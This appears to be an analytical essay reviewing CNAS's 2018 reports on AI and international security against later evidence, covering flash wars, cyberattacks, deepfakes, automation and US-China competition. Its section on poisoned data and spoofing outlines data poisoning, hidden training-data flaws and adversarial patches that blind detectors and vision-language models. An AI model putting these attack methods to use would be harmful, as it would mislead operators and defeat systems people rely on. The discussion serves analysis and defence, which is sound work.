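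The primer uses the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of unpredictable behaviour in software without machine learning. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), the firm's order system sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while processing 212 customer orders. That is almost 1,500 orders a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

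The failure was easier to explain than the word "unpredictability" suggests. Knight had left a defective function in its software since 2005, and a faulty update in late July 2012 brought it back into use. The function could not recognise when an order had been filled, so the system kept sending more. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking an adequate check of outgoing orders against incoming ones. Scharre and Horowitz recommended more realistic testing, which might have caught the fault. Even if testing had missed it, a simple limit on outgoing orders would have contained the damage.

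Markets also have circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. They guard against flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. They tripped more than 1,200 times across several markets on one day in 2015. In September 2018, three months after the primer, Scharre applied the comparison to combat in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy. He warned that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war", and that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

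An exchange can halt trading because the trades pass through it and the traders have accepted its rules. Two armies at war have no equivalent body that can impose a pause, and the winning side has little reason to want one.

A flash war might grow the way the textbook's price did. Suppose one side's machines answered every attack with 0.9983 times the force, and the other side's with 1.270589 times. The fighting would intensify by 26.8 percent a round, even though the first side always held back slightly. At one round a second, 51 rounds would take less than a minute. Real forces run out of ammunition, so the fighting could not grow for as long as the price did, but it might do serious harm before then.

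A military can, on its own, install the kind of control that Knight lacked, such as a limit on how many shots a system may fire before a person reauthorizes it. Such a control protects against malfunctions in the military's own systems, but it is harder to rely on in a fight between two automated forces, because the side that stops first may be destroyed.

Scharre still held to the idea in a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, where he said that war has no good way to call a timeout. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarised him as believing that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and that circuit breakers are vital. But he thought large-scale war at machine speed was several decades away. Warships have had automatic air defence modes since at least the 1980s, but crews have not used them widely in combat, so there is little experience to test his warning against.

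### Poisoned data and spoofing attacks

An enemy can cause many of these failures on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a system learns from. Twitter users did this in public to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and anti-Semitic language from them in less than 24 hours. A subtler attacker could plant a flaw in the training data and wait to exploit it until the system was in service. Liang and colleagues cite recent work that uses such hidden flaws against models that locate objects.

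Spoofing attacks target a system after it has been trained. The attacker's input may look like noise to a person but lead a neural network to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers had made a classifier identify a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, and a few black and white stickers were enough to make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign. Scharre and Horowitz imagined spoofing that would make a machine mistake a tank for a school bus, or a school bus for a tank. An attacker without the target's code can observe how the target responds, train a copy that behaves the same way, and look for inputs that fool the copy.

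The primer stated in 2018 that nobody had a workable defence. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the weakness has carried over to newer kinds of model. Liang and colleagues designed a patterned patch for each of eleven models and placed it on pictures of people. To rule out failures caused simply by covering part of the body, they counted only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch. The patterned patches hid the person from conventional object detectors in 18 to 78 percent of these pictures and from vision-language models in 9 to 58 percent.

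Some of the newer models also failed in a more dangerous way. When fooled, most of the detectors usually reported nothing, and an operator may notice that a target has vanished from the screen. Qwen3-VL-2B always reported a person, but in about a fifth of the pictures it confidently put the person in the wrong place, which gives the operator no such warning.

It is less clear how well this would work on a battlefield. Liang and colleagues added the patches digitally, knew every detail of the models and tested only fairly small models. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that attacks that succeed digitally can become much less effective in physical settings. It also lists an attack that sharply reduced a detector's accuracy using only the detector's scores, but the attackers used up to 110,000 queries and never tested it physically. An enemy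 could not easily query a missile that many times, though it could query a commercial model that a military had adapted. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) concludes from earlier research that patches work against almost every computer vision task. The primer was therefore right about the weakness, but its claim that researchers could exploit it "relatively easily" is better supported in the laboratory than in the field.

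### The capability-vulnerability tradeoff

Scharre and Horowitz thought even responsible governments would use AI before engineers had fixed these problems, just as they use computers for secret work despite the risk of hacking, because the advantages are too great to give up. Scharre and Horowitz called this the capability-vulnerability tradeoff.

This forecast is persuasive, but it is an incomplete guide to decisions because it gives no way to tell when a system is too flawed to use. An office network that thieves break into once a year may still be worth having, but a targeting system that an enemy can blind at the decisive moment may be worse than none, because its owner will have made plans that depend on it.

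The primer also added this discussion of decisions to the research it drew on. That research dealt with cleaning robots, simulated creatures and pictures of everyday objects. Scharre and Horowitz described how the same faults could occur in network defence and target recognition, discussed them alongside plane crashes and trading losses that officials already knew about, and assumed an enemy would look for them. Officials could use the primer to draw up questions for a contractor, but not to learn how often each fault occurs, because it gives almost no failure rates.

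The primer's main policy recommendation was that the US government spend more on AI safety, to make systems more robust, reliable and explainable, but it did not specify an amount or an agency. Some government research did address the problems it described. In *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues later cited a DARPA programme on resisting deception and an IARPA programme on detecting poisoned training data. Because they saw safety as "another way of saying effectiveness", they still wanted states to invest more in such work.

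By 2026 the Pentagon had openly accepted the tradeoff. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as it now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability.

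Hegseth still required the department to use AI securely and within the law, and the memo does not prove that any particular weapon is unsafe. But Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reported that Hegseth had listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where barriers now counted as operational risks, and that a new team could waive any requirement not set by statute. Scharre and Horowitz had expected governments to field flawed AI and wanted officials to reduce the flaws as far as possible, but officials who cut back on testing will find fewer of those flaws before an enemy does.

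## The July reports on uses of AI, social effects and competition between states

On 10 July, after its June primer on how AI works, CNAS published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018). In it, Horowitz, Scharre and four colleagues surveyed uses of AI in cyber operations, propaganda, intelligence and combat, and examined how its effects on jobs and politics might lead to conflict. A companion report on 25 July covered which countries would gain power from AI.

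### Cheaper cyberattacks

CNAS expected AI to change cyber operations mainly by reducing the labour each attack requires. Unskilled hackers, or "script kiddies", cannot write attack programs but can combine and run other people's. Machine learning would give them abilities that had required the resources of a state or a large company, and would let every attacker attempt more.

One way to find a flaw in a program is to feed it randomly altered files until it fails, which is slow because most alterations do nothing. Researchers at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had trained neural networks to predict which parts of a file were worth altering. CNAS expected this method to help attackers discover new vulnerabilities and defenders find and fix them.

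AI could also help attackers trick people. Phishing emails, which try to make people reveal their passwords, work best when the attacker tailors them to one victim, for example by posing as a colleague. Tailoring each email takes time, so attackers had to choose between sending good messages to a few people and crude ones to many. Software that tailors messages automatically lets attackers send good ones to many. CNAS also expected forged audio and video to extend these tricks to phone and video calls.

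By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI had increased the scale of attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were running AI hacking software built for red teams on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but the NCSC found that it exploited no new weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new capability.

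The NCSC's findings support CNAS's forecast that attackers would do more with less labour, but not its forecast that they would also use AI to discover new vulnerabilities. The best evidence that less skilled hackers benefit is a campaign in early 2026, reported in The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*. In about a month, the hackers broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, using commercial AI services to plan attacks and automate scripts. The hackers, whom Amazon's researchers judged to be of low to medium skill, got in through weak security settings rather than advanced flaws.

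The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, reported more than 200 incidents affecting critical British infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about 75 percent of them with suspected links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That period ended before the autumn rise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete unassisted doubles about every eight months.

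CNAS's advice on defence is still sound. CNAS pointed out that many attackers use old, well-known flaws that designers have not fixed, and proposed using AI to check software for them before release. In November 2026 Horne similarly blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

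### Tailored propaganda and forged recordings

CNAS also expected AI to make propaganda cheaper to tailor. A campaign could use people's online behaviour to write different messages for different groups, spread them through automated accounts, measure the reactions and adjust. Repetition also makes a subject seem important, so automated accounts can influence a debate without persuading anyone of a particular claim. CNAS cited Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to match messages to personality types. This shows that people were trying the method, but CNAS gave no figures on whether it changed votes.

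AI can also filter propaganda, though CNAS thought the tools for making it were often more advanced than those for detecting it. One algorithm from a fake-news competition had an 80 percent success rate. If a filter were right 80 percent of the time about both true and false stories, and 50 in every 1,000 stories were false, it would catch 40 false stories and wrongly flag 190 true ones. More than four-fifths of the stories it flagged would be true. This supports CNAS's view that a human has to stay in the loop when software filters content, although that person would have many flagged stories to check.

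CNAS worried more about forged recordings. Richard Nixon kept enough Senate support to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting, and lost it only after the White House tapes were released. If convincing forgeries had existed, he could have called the tapes fake. CNAS warned of an "end of truth", in which people retreat to news sources that each present their own version of reality.

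In July 2018, forged audio and video still seemed wrong even to untrained people, but CNAS thought forgeries would probably fool them in less than five years, or before July 2023. This was about right for speech. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (August 2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London found that listeners in an experiment recognised fake speech only 73 percent of the time, even though they were listening for it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people identified cloned voices as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. CNAS had quoted Farid in 2018 on the "arms race" between forgery and detection.

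Convincing video forgeries also appeared by the deadline, but at first they took more work to make. Imitations of the actor Tom Cruise fooled many TikTok viewers in 2021, though they required a skilled artist and a human double.

### Intelligence, combat and testing

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read or watch. CNAS expected AI to translate speech, sort video and flag unusual activity, so that analysts could concentrate on understanding the enemy. The Pentagon's Project Maven was already using neural networks to classify images from drones. CNAS did not expect AI to replace analysts, and noted that it was poor at reading comprehension and lacked common sense. AI has since largely overcome its weakness in reading comprehension, and people now routinely use general models to summarise documents.

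AI would both help and hinder spies. Facial recognition and leaked data would make false identities harder to maintain, while automatically generated records could give an undercover officer a more detailed past.

AI would change combat mainly by making it faster. Machines with authority to act would not have to wait for a person's approval, and software would help commanders follow events and send orders. Machines might also invent tactics. One AI system could try to send a radio signal while another tried to jam it, and both would improve, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. This kind of training suits radio better than most of warfare, because a simulator can easily check whether a signal got through.

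CNAS acknowledged that faster combat could leave humans with less control over a war, but it still wanted a whole-of-government effort to "rapidly integrate AI tools". It wanted safety and resistance to enemy manipulation to be key elements of that effort, and red teams to test each tool before use. Testing slows integration, and CNAS did not explain what officials should do when a red team finds a serious flaw in a tool that commanders want immediately. A red team also cannot fully reproduce what an enemy will do.

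### From lost jobs to conflict

CNAS also described how AI could lead indirectly to war. Machines take over tasks, and some workers lose their jobs or earn less. These workers protest or turn to nationalist movements, and may blame other countries. In the worst case, the result is civil war, authoritarian rule or conflict between states.

The number of jobs that would be displaced was hard to predict. CNAS cited a McKinsey estimate of 400 million by 2030, with a high estimate of 800 million, and a Forrester estimate of 24.7 million by 2027, which 14 million new jobs would partly offset. The studies differed in the workers they covered and in what they measured, so the range does not indicate how likely any outcome was.

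The link between job losses and war has the least support. CNAS noted that Western voters blamed immigration, outsourcing and trade with China, but not yet automation. This is consistent with the theory that jobs lost to machines could lead to conflict if voters wrongly blame another country. But voters would also blame trade if it really were the cause. CNAS also thought governments could keep automation from leading to war, for example through regulation or a universal basic income, a payment to everyone large enough to live on.

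To see which Americans would be most affected, CNAS's researchers made their own analysis. They took McKinsey's estimates of how much of the work in each sector machines could do, and compared them with official figures on the ages of workers in each sector. The usual way to combine such data is a weighted average:

*Exposure of an age group = the sum, over all sectors, of (share of the group working in that sector × share of that sector's tasks that machines could do)*

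In CNAS's data, the youngest workers were the most exposed to automation, especially those aged 16–19 and 20–24. An age group's exposure depends on which industries its members work in. Suppose machines could do 70 percent of the tasks in restaurants and 35 percent of those in hospitals. If 80 percent of teenage workers were in restaurants and the rest in hospitals, their exposure would be 63 percent. If 30 percent of middle-aged workers were in restaurants and the rest in hospitals, theirs would be 45.5 percent.

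The method shows that young people are concentrated in sectors where machines could do more of the work. CNAS attributed this to young people doing more routine tasks, but that explanation cannot be tested with sector averages, in which a restaurant's trainee and its manager have the same score. The method also does not show whether or when employers would find automation worth the cost. CNAS cautioned that the share of jobs lost would be much lower than the share of tasks that could be automated.

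It saw a "silver lining" in the result, because the youngest workers have the most time to get an education and adapt. Its researchers also worried that young people would lose the entry-level jobs that help pay for college.

Payroll data suggest that CNAS correctly identified who would suffer but was mostly wrong about the reason. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

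These occupations include software development, which usually requires a degree, whereas CNAS expected the damage to fall on less educated people doing routine work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience. If so, more education is a weaker remedy than CNAS hoped, because young people need entry-level jobs to get that experience.

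The cause is uncertain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. But the decline remained after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms, so a general cutback by employers is unlikely to explain all of it.

### National power and the spread of AI

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which CNAS published on 25 July 2018, proposed six elements of national power in AI: the right data, skilled people, computing power, organisations that can adopt AI well, cooperation between government and companies, and a willingness to use AI where other countries might hold back, for instance out of concern for privacy. CNAS did not rank them and admitted it was too early to know which would matter.

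Its historical examples emphasise adoption most. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but at first saw it as a way to provide spotters for its battleships. The United States and Japan realised it was a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship lost its dominance.

CNAS was more careful about data than Husain had been in March, when he cited China's millions of surveillance cameras. Data from different sources is less interchangeable than refined oil. A large store of mobile phone data, for example, is useless for training a system to recognise objects in satellite images. A country's total amount of data is therefore a poor indicator of its military strength.

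CNAS's account of how AI spreads is the most useful part of the report. Training a leading system takes large amounts of computing power and often specialised chips, which gives rich countries and companies an advantage. But the result is software that can run on far less hardware than training required, so if its maker releases or exports it, others can use it without being able to build it. Danzig had also expected new technology to spread quickly, and CNAS explained why this might happen even when the technology was expensive to develop.

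Some military uses would spread faster than others. Companies everywhere have reasons to improve image recognition, so no country can keep a lead in it for long. Software for managing a battle has fewer civilian uses and is easier to keep from rivals.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, have since borne out much of this. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them were on average about three months behind the best closed models. The NCSC judged that releasing capable open models probably makes it easier for others to build similar ones. In November it reported that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models", which shows that such models have also reached people far less capable than the companies that trained them.

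The forecast still has limits. Some attackers were buying illegal access to commercial models, which suggests that open models did not meet every need. A state that wants to use an open, general model in combat also needs its own data, equipment and training.

### China, the United States and the race to the bottom

CNAS thought China and the United States were ahead of all other countries in AI. The United States had the best universities and academic researchers, and its companies held huge amounts of data. China also had plenty of data, as well as closer ties between companies and the state and a national AI plan, issued in July 2017. According to CNAS, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 was a "Sputnik moment" for China, whose military leaders saw that AI might disrupt command and decision-making. Chinese companies had been working on AI for years before the government made it a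 national priority.

The Chinese plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by 2030. Husain probably got the $150 billion he described in March as annual spending from this target. If so, he was comparing the planned size of a whole industry with the US government's research budget.

CNAS accepted the comparison with the Space Race only in part, because only two countries could compete in space, while many were investing in AI. Small, rich countries such as Israel and Singapore might gain the most relative to their size, because AI lets them replace scarce workers with capital. According to the report, Indian AI start-ups had raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017, and Russia invested little overall but was openly developing AI weapons.

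CNAS warned that more intense competition could lead to a race to the bottom among companies and countries, making accidents more likely in civilian and military systems.

The report ended with eleven recommendations, starting with a national AI strategy. CNAS wanted more money for security research that companies would not fund, easier government purchasing, better technical education and immigration rules that attract talented researchers. It also wanted the United States to protect intellectual property and restrict exports of sensitive technology. The March briefing had no way to check who was ahead, and the report recommended a programme to measure AI progress around the world that would have provided one.

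Three recommendations relate to the race to the bottom: more investment in AI safety, red teams, and international norms that the United States would develop with "like-minded allies". The first two would make American systems safer. The norms would do less to stop the race, because the countries most likely to frighten each other into cutting corners on safety are rivals. Danzig had recognized this a month earlier and wanted agreements with opponents.

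### The arms race dispute

The recommendations also appear beside a warning that the "stakes in the race for AI leadership are high". Less than a year later, Scharre, who had helped write the report, criticized this kind of language in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). He argued that the story of an "AI arms race" misrepresented the risks and added new ones, since officials who believe that a rival is about to win have a reason to skip tests.

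Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, went further and denied that an arms race existed. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of its budget.

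That figure is a level of spending, whereas Wallace's definition is about growth. The conclusion still holds because doubling AI spending in one year would have raised the total budget by only about 0.7 percent. But the test is based on spending, and AI might change warfare a great deal while costing little compared with ships and aircraft.

Scharre thought the competition would be dangerous even if nobody called it a "race". He described it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe. If one country lets machines make faster decisions, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if the decisions are worse. The main reply to those who blame the language is that states would still have these reasons to compete without it.

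His example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft. During its development, managers under pressure to meet a schedule carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case shows that armed forces do cut testing to save time, but the pressure came from a funding deadline, so avoiding talk of a race would not have prevented the cuts.

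Scharre advised governments to stop claiming there was an AI arms race, to invest visibly in testing and to look for agreements with rivals. The Pentagon ignored the advice about language in its AI strategy of January 2026, which put speed and dominance first. This is close to what Scharre had feared, though Hegseth might have wanted fewer obstacles to new weapons even without talk of a race.
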